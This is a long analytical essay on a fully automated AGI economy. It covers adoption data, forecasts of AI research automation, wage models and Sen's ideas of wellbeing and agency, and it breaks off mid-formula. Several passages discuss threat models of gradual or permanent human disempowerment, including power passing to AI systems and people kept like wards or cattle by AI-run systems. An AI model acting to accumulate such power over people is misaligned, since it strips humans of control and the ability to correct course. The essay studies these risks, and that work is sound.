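# Survival, Wellbeing and Human Agency in a Fully Automated World

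## What a fully automated world would be

In a fully automated world, machines would do all the work an economy needs, from growing food and generating power to nursing the sick and managing firms. No country has come near this, though people have long hoped for it and feared it. In *Economic Possibilities for Ourselves*, the economic historian Robert Skidelsky finds the wish to escape the "curse of work" in thinkers from Aristotle to Bertrand Russell, and he dates the fear of labour-saving machines to the start of the Industrial Revolution. Some of the world's largest companies are now trying to build a system that could do everything a worker does.

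Such a system is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Definitions vary widely, and the one that best fits this subject comes from economics. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work that people now do. Economists call computing power "compute", meaning the total capacity of the chips and data centres available to run AI systems, which is finite at any given moment. Restrepo's definition also covers physical work, assuming that computers can control whatever machinery a job requires.

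A world could have AGI and still be a long way from full automation.

### Can, pays, and allowed

Discussions of full automation often fail to distinguish three claims: that machines can do all the work, that it makes economic sense to have them do it, and that people allow it. Any one of these can be false while the other two are true.

Being able to automate every job would not make it sensible to do so immediately, because compute is scarce. Restrepo asks his readers to imagine an AI system that performs as well as the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. Even if that system existed, it might use so much compute that the same chips would earn more doing something else, in which case the human therapist would keep her practice because she costs less. A rough comparison with the human brain shows how scarce compute is. Restrepo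 cites estimates of 10²¹ operations per second for all the computers in the economy, and of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a single brain. On those figures, all the computers running at full capacity would match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. The comparison is rough because a program need not copy a brain to do a brain's job, and because the estimate of total capacity dates from 2023.

Even if the price falls, some patients will still want a person. Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for a missing "human touch", and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better diagnostician because it lacked one. That argument is hard to resist for the child, but less clear for therapy, where part of what a patient wants may be that another human being understands, which more computing does not supply. There is a little evidence of such preferences today. In a survey by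 the trade publication PYMNTS, *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 23% of small firms reported gaining customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work. But those customers were choosing between people and the AI of 2026, so their choice is weak evidence of how they would treat something much better.

Judges are a harder case. A machine might read every filing, find every precedent and write clearer reasons than any court in the country, for a few cents a case. It would be capable of the work and economical to use, but it still would not be a judge. A ruling binds people because of the office held by whoever gives it, and the law determines who may hold that office. Better performance might persuade a legislature to change the law, but the machine's rulings would not be binding until the law changed.

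Researchers who survey AI experts knowingly set this problem aside. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any aspect of a job for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as acceptance as a jury member. An earlier survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), excluded tasks "legally or culturally restricted to humans". This is reasonable for forecasting technology, but it means that "full automation of labor", as Grace and colleagues use the phrase, covers only the first two claims, that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

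A fully automated world requires all three claims to hold for all the work the economy depends on. A society could keep its human potters and novelists and still be fully automated, as long as its food and power did not depend on them. Which work the economy depends on is open to dispute. Restrepo lists policing as work that must expand for the economy to keep growing and judicial work as work that need not, but it is hard to see how policing would function for long without judicial work.

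### Wages and everything else

Most adults sell their work for wages or depend on someone who does. The rest of their income comes from owning things (shares, land, a house, a pension fund) or from transfers, which are payments from governments or relatives that don't require work in return. The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to human work, and in rich countries it has long been somewhat more than half.

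Full automation would push the labour share of income towards zero. In Restrepo's model, this happens even though people still earn wages, because income from compute grows until wages are a negligible part of the total. Whether or not wages vanished, ownership and transfers would have to provide most of the income that wages provide now, and a person with neither would have little claim on the output of a very rich economy.

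The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that within a century people would need to work perhaps fifteen hours a week, and that their real difficulty would be to use the freedom "wisely, agreeably, and well". Living standards in rich countries rose roughly as he expected, but hours fell much less, and a full-time job still takes about 35 to 40 hours a week. Skidelsky concludes from the historical record that mechanisation did reduce working time, but usually after a long delay, and that it raised living standards even where it ruined particular trades, as the power loom ruined the handloom weavers. Those who think AI will be different point out that earlier machines mostly replaced muscle, so displaced workers or their descendants could move to tasks that no machine could perform. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models this by ordering every task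 in the economy by how much compute a machine would need to perform it, with automation as a threshold that moves up the order. Plenty of work has so far remained above the threshold, but if it passes the last task, there will be no tasks left that only people can perform.

### How far automation has gone

The best regular measure of AI use in business is a fortnightly US Census Bureau survey, which asks firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the results, puts the share of firms using AI at 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The figure for the start of November 2026 was 25.0%, but the Bureau had by then reworded its question. Because of an executive order, it now asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence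 or AI)", as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Adoption has run a little ahead of what firms expected. In the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December to early May, between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

Other ways of counting give much higher numbers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts the share of firms using AI last winter at 18%, or 32% when each firm is weighted by its number of employees. The weighted share is higher because big firms use AI more than small ones. On Willison's averages, about 41% of firms with 250 or more employees use it. Among individuals, about 41% reported using generative AI for work in November 2025, according to Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026).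 The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) shows more than half of businesses paying for an AI product by September 2026, but that figure comes from Ramp, a corporate-card company whose customers are not a random sample of American firms.

None of these figures measures automation, because a bakery that drafts its advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as a firm that has automated its back office. The PYMNTS survey comes closer, though it relies on what small firms reported about themselves. Six in ten of those using AI said they produced more without adding staff, and 26% had skipped a hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off in response to AI. So far, AI has affected jobs in these firms mainly through skipped hires, which outnumbered layoffs by roughly four to one.

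AI research is the most important occupation to track, because if AI takes over the work of improving AI, every other forecast changes. Most of the evidence on this comes from the AI companies themselves. *2027*, a post on the personal blog The Random Archivist and a weak source, relays two such self-reports from the autumn of 2026: OpenAI rated its model Astra 6.2 "High" for the ability to improve AI, and Google's chief executive told investors that AI was already speeding up the training and release of Google's models.

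One company, Anthropic, has had a limited outside check. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers there for 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded in November that AI progress at the company was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. An Anthropic co-founder agreed with much of this but said the exact speed-up was hard to determine. Almost nobody outside the company can check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary.

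### When it might come

METR's estimate led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to move their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. This forecast covers only AI research, not other occupations such as nursing or electrical work.

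The technology writer Ramez Naam interprets the same autumn differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compares forecasts of how long a task AI can complete with data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use it, and finds that real work is messier and the tasks AI finishes are far shorter. He argues that the gap between OpenAI's internal results and the forecasts widened from June to October. These figures also come from the companies themselves. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published the same detail. The alarming estimate and his lower one could both be right, because they largely describe different laboratories, one through test scores and the other through everyday work.

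Broader panels give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026 about a demanding milestone, AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting contests) in 2047.

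The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled published AI researchers since 2016. In the first round, respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2047 in Grace and colleagues' 2023 round and to 2042 in the latest round, which the Hungarian news site Portfolio summarises in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate most of the developments that alarmed Lifland and colleagues. The survey also probably underrepresents researchers at the leading companies.

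When asked about occupations instead of tasks, the same respondents gave even odds that machines could do every occupation by 2098, 56 years later than their date for tasks. This is odd, because an occupation seems to be just a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in 2023 and could not explain it. One of their suggestions is that people asked about occupations think about adoption, despite being told not to. If so, part of the 56-year gap is the difference between what machines can do and what people will let them do. Smaller changes in wording also matter. In 2023, respondents asked to name the year for a given probability put the all-tasks milestone 17 years away, while those asked to name the probability for a given year put it 34 years away. Informed opinion is far from settled, so no single date is very reliable.

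### Whether it has to happen

In an October 2026 essay, the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that AI, like any technology, can develop in more than one direction, so full automation is not inevitable, although forecasts of its date can make it seem so. Developers could instead build systems that make people and teams more capable. Unger and Narayanan do not oppose automation as such, but they consider the attempt to automate all labour "deeply unpromising on both technical and economic grounds". They blame the dominance of this goal partly on commercial incentives and partly on the culture of computer science.

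As an alternative, they want agents that expose their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, respond fast enough for a person to stay absorbed in the work, and accept steering along the way. To show what is at stake, they imagine a world without open-source software, in which coding systems learned to produce finished programs that no human could read. Those systems would replace programmers, whereas real ones write readable code that programmers can inspect, correct and build on.

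The opposing view is that competition will lead to full automation regardless of what anyone wants. If a machine can do an accountant's job for a tenth of the salary, a firm that switches can cut its prices, and a firm that keeps its accountants loses customers until it switches too or closes. Similar pressure may lead to the automation of decisions as well as tasks.

This argument depends on a machine working alone outperforming a machine and a person working together. While people still add something, competition rewards firms that combine the two well, and Unger and Narayanan hope to use this competition to steer AI from the bottom up, through markets. Their case is weaker for a world in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply. Employing a person would then just add cost, and people would keep their jobs only where law or custom required it or customers would pay extra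 for a person. Some such protections could last, as the example of the judge suggests, but someone would have to choose them and keep choosing them even though machines were cheaper.

If machines came to do all the work, by either route, would people stay alive, would they live well, and would they still be in charge of their own lives and their societies?

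## Survival, wellbeing and agency as three separate conditions

Staying alive, living well and having a say tend to go together today. Most of the countries where people live longest are rich, and many of them are democracies. Under full automation, a society could have some of the three without the others. A machine economy might feed everyone without giving anyone a say, and a community that insisted on governing itself might end up poorer than its neighbours.

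### Staying alive

For individuals, survival means not dying early, and statisticians measure it mainly by life expectancy. In *Freedom of Choice*, Amartya Sen (1987) calls the ability to avoid premature death "a momentous capability" and shows that a country's income is a poor guide to it. In 1984 South Africa's income per head was about seven times that of Sri Lanka or China, but its life expectancy was 54 years, compared with 70 in Sri Lanka and 69 in China. Sen attributes the difference largely to public provision of food and health care in the two poorer countries. Enormous output in a fully automated economy would likewise not guarantee that people lived long lives.

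Survival can improve even while life gets harder. In England and Wales, life expectancy rose by six or seven years in each of the two decades that contained a world war, and by one to four years in each of the other decades between 1901 and 1960. Sen attributes the larger gains to wartime governments distributing food and medical care more evenly to keep people fit.

For a population, survival means that humanity continues. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a study of how AI could cause a global catastrophe, defines extinction as having no living member of *Homo sapiens* left. By this definition, a disaster that killed billions but left some survivors would be a terrible failure of individual survival but not extinction.

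A generation could be healthy, live to about a hundred and have no children. Nobody would die early, so individual survival would be as good as it could be. For the first forty or fifty years, these people could change their minds. After that, even the youngest women would be too old to conceive naturally, and the last person would die about fifty years later. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a population that can no longer reproduce is not yet extinct, and that whether it becomes extinct depends on biology and on the technology still available, such as stored embryos.

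### Living well

Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person living it, which is different from how much that person owns. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) compares two poor men. One earns more and eats more than the other, but his life is going worse because a fast metabolism and a parasitic disease leave him weaker and more undernourished.

Most philosophical theories of wellbeing are based on pleasure, satisfied desires or objective goods. They lead to different conclusions about how well off a person would be in a situation that full automation might produce. Machines house her comfortably, feed her well, treat her illnesses and introduce her to people she likes. They also decide where she lives, what she eats and how she spends each day, without consulting her. She is content. This section calls her a ward, after the legal term for someone in a guardian's care.

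On a pleasure theory, her life goes well, because all that counts is how her experiences feel to her. Making her own decisions would matter only if it made her feel better, and it might make her feel worse. The best-known objection to this theory is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experience its user wants. Sen gives a plainer objection, describing a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or social pressure has taught to be satisfied. He finds it impossible to believe that such a person is doing well. He accepts that happiness is valuable, but not that it is the only valuable thing.

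Sen's example of the labourer is persuasive, but it does not settle the ward's case, because the labourer's sickness and exhaustion are enough to explain why his life seems bad, and the ward is healthy and rested. The disabled man in *Freedom of Choice*, who has come to terms with being unable to move about freely, is a closer case. He may be perfectly happy, so Sen argues that a measure of happiness would miss what he lacks. A defender of the ward's life could still reply that mobility is a plain physical good, while making decisions is a chore that many people gladly hand over when they can.

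Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires come true, whether or not she feels anything when they do. If the ward wants to run her own life, her life is going badly in that respect, however pleasant it is. If she has no such wish, her lack of control does not make her life worse. But her keepers may have shaped her wishes, since someone who has never decided anything may not want to start. Some desire theorists therefore count only the desires a person would have if she were well informed and free of manipulation, but it is hard to say what someone raised as a ward would want under those conditions.

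Sen's more basic objection to desire theories is that people generally desire things because they value them, so it is odd to explain the value by the desire. He also thinks a person can say, without contradiction, that he still values something he lacks and has learned to be happy without it. A ward who said this about her freedom would feel fine but judge that her life was missing something. Felt and self-judged wellbeing can therefore differ in the same person.

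According to objective theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Health, knowledge and friendship are common candidates, and some philosophers add achievement and autonomy. The ward has her health and her friends. If autonomy belongs on the list, she lacks part of a good life, but a theorist who includes it has already assumed that lacking autonomy makes her life worse.

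Sen's own view is closest to this family. He judges a person's life by her "functionings", the things she manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or appearing in public without shame, and by her "capabilities", her ability to achieve them. Options therefore have a value that they lack in standard consumer theory, where a shopper who loses every option except the one she was about to pick is exactly as well off as before. Sen imagines someone who can choose among four ways of life, picks the first, and then loses access to the other three. He says, cautiously, that it is "not absurd" to think her standard of living has fallen. His case is milder than the ward's, because the ward never picked the first way of life at all.

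### Wellbeing and agency

In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his Dewey Lectures published in 1985, Sen considers people in terms of both wellbeing and agency, and holds that neither can be reduced to the other. A person's wellbeing is how well her own life is going, while her agency, in Sen's sense, is how far she can pursue and achieve her aims, many of which may have nothing to do with her own good.

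In *The Standard of Living*, Sen gives the example of someone who fights successfully for a cause but greatly harms her own wellbeing, perhaps even dying for it. If helping a neighbour leaves a person happier on balance, her wellbeing has risen, and Sen calls this "sympathy". He calls it "commitment" if she helps even though it leaves her worse off. In that case, if we looked only at her wellbeing, we would see only a loss.

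His contrast between fasting and starving is about options. Two people are equally undernourished, one because she is too poor to buy food and the other because his religion leads him to go without. A doctor who examined them might find no difference, but only the religious man is fasting, because he could have eaten.

Sen later combined these ideas in a table, reproduced in Pomona College's teaching notes *The capabilities approach*. The table has wellbeing and agency on one axis, and achievement and the freedom to achieve on the other. The starving woman lacks both nourishment and the freedom to get it. The fasting man lacks only nourishment, and he may be achieving an aim he cares about more. The ward is nourished but has no say in the matter.

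Sen's notion of agency is broad, since a person's aims can extend to the fate of people on the other side of the world. It helps to split this notion when thinking about full automation. One part is personal agency, which is a person's ability to form aims, choose among real options and affect what happens in her own life.

Even this definition is hard to apply if the machines can predict what the ward would choose and give her exactly that. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2001), discussing Sen, distinguishes direct control, in which a person's choice determines what happens, from indirect control, in which what she would have chosen determines it. The ward has indirect control over nearly everything, which is worth having and may be the best that a patient who cannot communicate after a stroke can hope for. But what the ward would choose depends on what she is like now, so keepers who can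 shape her tastes can make her choices fit their plans. The process also matters, as well as the result. *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2020) gives a legal parallel: sentencing someone without a proper trial can infringe her rights whatever the outcome of a fair trial might have been. Choosing among real options requires direct control, so the ward lacks personal agency even if the machines give her exactly what she would have chosen.

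### Running one's own day and running a country

A person may have plenty of control over her own life and none over the society around her. A well-paid foreign engineer in an absolute monarchy can choose her job, flat and friends, but she has no vote, and even the king's own subjects cannot remove him. The reverse is also common. A nursing-home resident in a self-governing country may vote in every election while the staff decide when she gets up and what she has for dinner.

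Collective agency is people's ability to steer their economy, culture and government together, and to reverse earlier choices. Drawing on Sen's work, Garza-Vázquez (2022) describes it as a population's opportunity to identify, organise and act as a unit in pursuit of common goals. He proposes to measure it through three freedoms: to imagine things together, to organise around shared goals, and to achieve them. An automated society could lose these freedoms at different times, so counting elections would not show whether people could still achieve their goals. They might hold lively debates and free elections long after losing the means to carry out their decisions, perhaps because nobody still knew how to run the power grid without the machines.

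Because collective agency belongs to a group, no single member needs to have much of it. Fifty million voters can throw out a government even though a single vote almost never decides an election. It also matters who is in the group. If a dozen owners directed all the machines, humans would still steer the economy, but nearly everyone would have lost their say. Most people would also have no influence if a great deal of power passed to the AI systems themselves. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask readers to consider this possibility in *Gradual Disempowerment*, observing that debate often focuses on power concentrated among a few people.

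### Four ways to live

The table below applies these definitions to four groups of people. The groups cover the main combinations of high and low wellbeing with high and low agency.

| Case | Individual survival | Population survival | Wellbeing | Personal agency | Collective agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free citizens of a rich country | Long lives | Yes, with enough births | High | High | High |
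| A poor self-governing community | Shorter lives | Yes, with enough births | Poor health, perhaps high satisfaction | Limited by poverty | High within its own affairs |
| Contented wards | Long lives | Yes, if their keepers arrange it | High, at least as felt | None | None |
| People kept like farm cattle | Lives as long as the keepers find useful | Yes, if the keepers want it | Low | None | None |

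The poor community shows that agency depends partly on wealth. Sen quotes the economist Frank Knight's remark that freedom to do something is meaningless to a person who lacks the means to do it. Villagers may vote on everything that concerns the village, but a villager who cannot afford the bus to the nearest clinic has little choice about her treatment. Full automation could therefore give people more agency over their own lives by making them richer, but less collective agency if machines took over the decisions that people used to make together.

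The cattle comparison comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, where Kulveit and colleagues imagine people in an economy run by AI, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". It appears in their discussion of absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs in an ostensibly wealthy economy. They contrast this with relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose their share of economic influence. The quoted words would describe contented wards just as well, but keepers treat cattle differently. Beef cattle on industrial farms spend much of their lives in confinement, and most go to slaughter within about three years, although cattle can live for fifteen or twenty. With more than a billion cattle in the world, the population is thriving even though individual animals die very young, which is the opposite of the long-lived generation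 without children.

The comparison does not extend to motive. Farmers keep cattle because they can sell the meat and milk, but a fully automated economy would have no such use for people.

Sen compares living standards using a rule called dominance, under which one is higher than another if it includes more of some valued thing and no less of any other. The rule can also rank these lives if agency is counted among the valued things. The free citizens then rank above the wards, and the wards rank above the people kept like cattle. The rule cannot rank the wards against the poor community, because each has more of some valued thing.

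Deciding which group has the better life requires weighting wellbeing against agency. Suppose, for illustration, that the wards score 8 out of 10 for wellbeing and 1 for agency, while the poor community scores 4 and 7. If agency gets a weight of *w* and wellbeing gets 1 − *w*, the wards' total is 8 − 7*w* and the community's is 4 + 3*w*. The wards score higher whenever *w* is below 0.4. Sen recommends using ranges of weights instead of exact ones, and in this example someone who is sure only that *w* lies between 0.5 and 0.8 can still conclude that the poor community has the better life. It is a separate question whether agency deserves any weight beyond its contribution to wellbeing.

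### Why "flourishing" is the wrong word for the factual question

Flourishing means living well in the full sense, and on some theories this includes achievement and agency. If such a theory is right, it is true by definition that people cannot flourish without agency, and no evidence about how people live could show otherwise.

The factual question is whether people without agency would feel well, be satisfied with their lives, stay healthy and have a sense of purpose. The answer is open only if the measure of wellbeing does not already include agency. If a wellbeing questionnaire includes the item "I feel in control of my life", people with more control will tend to score higher partly because that item measures their sense of control. Sen's approach can have the same effect. He suggests describing functionings in a "refined" way, so that choosing a meal when others are available is a different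 achievement from eating the same meal with no alternative. On that description, the ward's dinner differs from a free citizen's even when the food is identical. This is a sensible way to describe a whole life, but it is poorly suited to testing whether losing agency damages health or happiness.

Agency may still be valuable even if a measure of wellbeing leaves it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* lists agency, efficiency and procedural fairness as values other than wellbeing that Sen's followers often consider. If researchers found that wards did very well on every measure of wellbeing, people could still disagree about whether the wards had lost something important.

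### When a loss of agency is permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "permanent human disempowerment" only for cases where humanity has permanently lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic means of regaining it. Depending on machines or temporarily handing over decisions does not by itself meet this definition. Humanity could be permanently disempowered in this sense even if the population remained large, healthy and prosperous.

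Suppose a country lets an AI system set its interest rates. If the legislature can end the arrangement, and enough economists can still do the job, the country has only delegated a task. Thirty years later, the legislature may still have the legal power to end the arrangement, but the last people who knew how to run a central bank have retired, and every commercial bank has built its software around the system. If ending the arrangement would wreck the payment system, taking back control may no longer be realistic. This is only one institution, but the same thing could happen in many at once.

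Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to separate the present situation from the outlook. *H*, which runs from 0 to 1, is how much effective influence people have at a given time. *Q* is the probability that people will keep or recover meaningful agency, given that some hazardous process is under way. Applied to single countries, an occupied country with powerful allies might have a low *H* and a fairly high *Q*, while a comfortable democracy that is forgetting how to run its own infrastructure might have a high *H* and a low *Q*. The numbers for *H* are only a rough guide, because they offer no calibrated way to measure influence. A low *Q* is a forecast of permanent loss, which is weaker than evidence that the loss has occurred.

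Permanence matters because it removes the chance to correct mistakes. Wards can
 dismiss their keepers if the care gets worse, or if their grandchildren want a different life, but only while they still have some means of doing so. After that, all later generations inherit the arrangement, including people who would never have agreed to it. The childless generation faces a similar deadline, since without new technology it has only several decades to reverse its decision.

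Permanence is also hard to establish. A society that has not regained control after fifty years might do so in the next fifty, so anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why there is no realistic way of regaining control. "Realistic" is vague, since two people could agree that an uprising had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success and disagree about whether that made it realistic. Kulveit and colleagues use the looser phrase "effectively irreversible", which leaves the same question open.

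Survival and agency are separate conditions, but the risks to them need not be independent, and Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying the probabilities as if they were. If humanity had a 90% chance of avoiding extinction and a 90% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment, its chance of avoiding both could be from 80% to 90%. Multiplying gives 81%, which is correct only if neither outcome makes the other more or less likely. That is doubtful, because people who have lost all influence have also lost most of their means of protecting themselves.

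## Whether people could afford to live without jobs

Someone who lost her wages to machines might still have income from property or transfers. She would be unable to afford to live only if her total income bought less than subsistence, the minimum she needs to consume to stay alive. A collapse in wages would therefore badly hurt people with no other income, but it would not necessarily leave anyone hungry.

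### What would set a wage

In Restrepo's model, people or computers can do any kind of work, and computers need a certain amount of compute for each. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy or logistics, and supplementary if it can, as with pottery or hotel service. As compute accumulates, computers come to do every kind of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People keep doing some supplementary work because the compute is more valuable elsewhere.

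This changes how labour and compute combine. While some essential tasks still need people, more compute makes those people more valuable, much as more trucks make drivers more valuable. Once machines can do every essential task, compute and labour simply add up. If all work is bottleneck work, total output is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

where *Q* is the machines' compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replace every human worker, and *A* is what one unit of compute produces.

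Every wage then has a ceiling. If the computing needed to replace a bookkeeper could earn $40,000 a year in another use, no employer would pay her more than that, because renting the computing would be cheaper. Potters whose work hasn't been automated earn less than their ceiling, because above it employers would save money by replacing them. In this model, wages stay above zero but stop rising as the economy grows.

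If better software halved the compute needed for every kind of work, each unit of compute would produce twice as much, and a bookkeeper's wage would stay the same. Her wage would fall only if machines improved faster at bookkeeping than at other work.

Labour's share of income can be at most *H*/(*Q* + *H*), where *Q* is the machines' computing power and *H* is the computing power needed to replace all human workers. Suppose all 8 billion people work, and replacing each of them takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, the low estimate for a human brain. *H* is then 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second. If *Q* is 8 × 10²⁷, labour gets at most about 1% of income. If *Q* is 8 × 10²⁹, it gets at most about 0.01%. The wage is the same in both cases, because each worker still saves 10¹⁶ operations a second and each operation is still worth the same. Labour's share is smaller in the second case because the economy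 is about a hundred times larger.

Compute would have to double about 23 times to grow from 10²¹, Restrepo's figure for all the world's computers, to 8 × 10²⁷. Restrepo assumes that compute will keep growing, but Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a formal reply to his chapter, doubt that it will grow so easily. They note that the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. They also cite an estimate that, for visual tasks computers can already do, employing people would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The chip figures are old, though, and the specialised chips that run AI kept improving for longer. If compute grows more slowly, the labour share will take longer to shrink, and it will stop shrinking if compute stops growing.

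A bigger exception to the ceiling is work that customers value because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle is part of what fans pay for. Compute can't replace that struggle, so an athlete's pay depends on what people will spend on sport. If the owners of the machines spent a tenth of all income on the work of human athletes, cooks and musicians, the labour share could not fall below a tenth, however much compute there was.

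### Why comparative advantage does not keep wages up

People who expect human work to survive often cite comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Each should specialize in what it can make while giving up the least of other goods.

Suppose a machine can bake 100 loaves or sew 50 shirts in an hour, while a person can bake one loaf or sew a fifth of a shirt. To bake a loaf, the machine gives up half a shirt and the person gives up only a fifth of one, so she should bake and buy her shirts. If there are enough machines to make both goods, a loaf trades for half a shirt. She gains from trade because an hour's baking gets her half a shirt instead of the fifth she could have sewn. But she still earns only one loaf an hour, and a million more machines would not raise that.

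Her pay would rise if only people did the baking, because bread would become scarcer relative to everything else and its price would go up. Restrepo explains why this would not last for bottleneck work. The supply of human labour is fixed, so an economy that reserved an essential task for people could not keep growing, and it would become profitable to automate that task too. He adds that Ricardo's original example, with two countries and two goods, requires only one country to specialise. The other, if it has enough resources, makes both goods, and its costs set the price at which they trade.

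Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, points out that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy enough food. Someone who will work for nothing can always find something to do. A baker, for example, needs an oven as well as her own labor. If a machine could bake 100 loaves an hour in the same oven, the machine's owner could pay far more for the oven than she could.

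### Would wages be higher than before AGI?

Restrepo also reaches a much more hopeful result, that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. He proves this by imagining that 1% of workers, with the usual mix of skills, move to a zone without AGI, where they produce as much as they did before AGI. The rest of the economy would lose what these workers had been adding to it, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If those wages were lower than the value of what they produce in the zone, moving them there would raise total output. But a competitive economy in this model already produces as much as it can, so these workers must already earn at least their old wages.

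The result concerns total wages, so particular workers can still lose badly. It also takes "before AGI" to mean an economy with no compute at all, whereas workers today already use many machines. Thompson and colleagues therefore doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would help workers, and they note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

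Restrepo could be right and people could still become much poorer. Suppose a meal takes an hour of growing and an hour of cooking, so a person working alone makes four meals in an eight-hour day. Then machines that can grow food become plentiful. She now cooks all day, makes eight meals, and can keep almost all of their value because cooks are scarce. Later, the machines can also cook as fast as she does. A day's work now adds four meals whether she or a machine does it, so her wage falls back to four. She has lost about half her income, even though she never earned less than she did at the start. People today are probably somewhere in the middle stage.

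In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh find a similar rise and fall in wages across a whole economy. Automating some tasks makes workers more valuable in the remaining ones, but as automation spreads, there are too many workers for the tasks that still need them, and wages can collapse before every task is automated. Building more machines and factories raises wages again, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. The table shows the four paths they simulate.

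| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of tasks each period, never all | Rise forever, about as fast as over the past century |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within five years | Collapse on a shorter schedule |
| Large early burst | Many tasks soon, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then recover and grow with output |

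The collapse doesn't contradict Restrepo. In the basic version of this model, as in the kitchen, the wage under full automation is what people would earn without machines at the same general level of technology. Whether people could live on that wage depends on how far technology has advanced by then. Korinek and Suh find that automating research would raise wages and all other income. Society could also keep labour scarce by reserving enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, or it could slow automation down. Slowing it would help workers but reduce output by a growing fraction.

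The losses would be uneven. In Restrepo's model, wages adjust gradually if compute is scarce, and suddenly if compute is plentiful and each new algorithm takes over a task at once. In the sudden case, workers whose tasks machines cannot yet do earn a temporary premium. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, sees something similar in the trades, where construction workers on data centres earn about 32% more than those on other projects. Even the extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has no collapse by 2030. In that case, GDP is 32% higher and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% below where they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster than they otherwise would.

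### When land and energy run short

The zone without AGI needs land and fuel. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if production also needs finite resources like these, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their podcast, the economists Benzell and Fradkin say they think this is a serious gap. Benzell compares the proof to the old idea that anyone can go into the forest, take some wood and make a knife, and says that a powerful AI might need the wood first. Still, Benzell gave a 70% chance, and Fradkin an 80% chance, that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are now.

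Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and income from land combined would still rise. The second reply is true of people as a group, but it doesn't help a tenant, whose landlord collects the income from land.

Rising rent can use up a wage quite quickly. If rent starts at 10% of a wage that never rises, and grows by 10% a year, it takes the entire wage in about 24 years. A tenant who needs half her wage for food and other necessities can no longer afford the rent after about 17 years. If her wage grows by 3% a year, rent takes about 35 years to reach her entire wage. These growth rates are only illustrations, but Restrepo's model predicts a flat wage in the long run, and any steady rise in rents would eventually overtake it.

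Barnett builds the same concern into a standard production function:

*Y* = *A L*ᵃ *K*ᵇ *W*ᶜ, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

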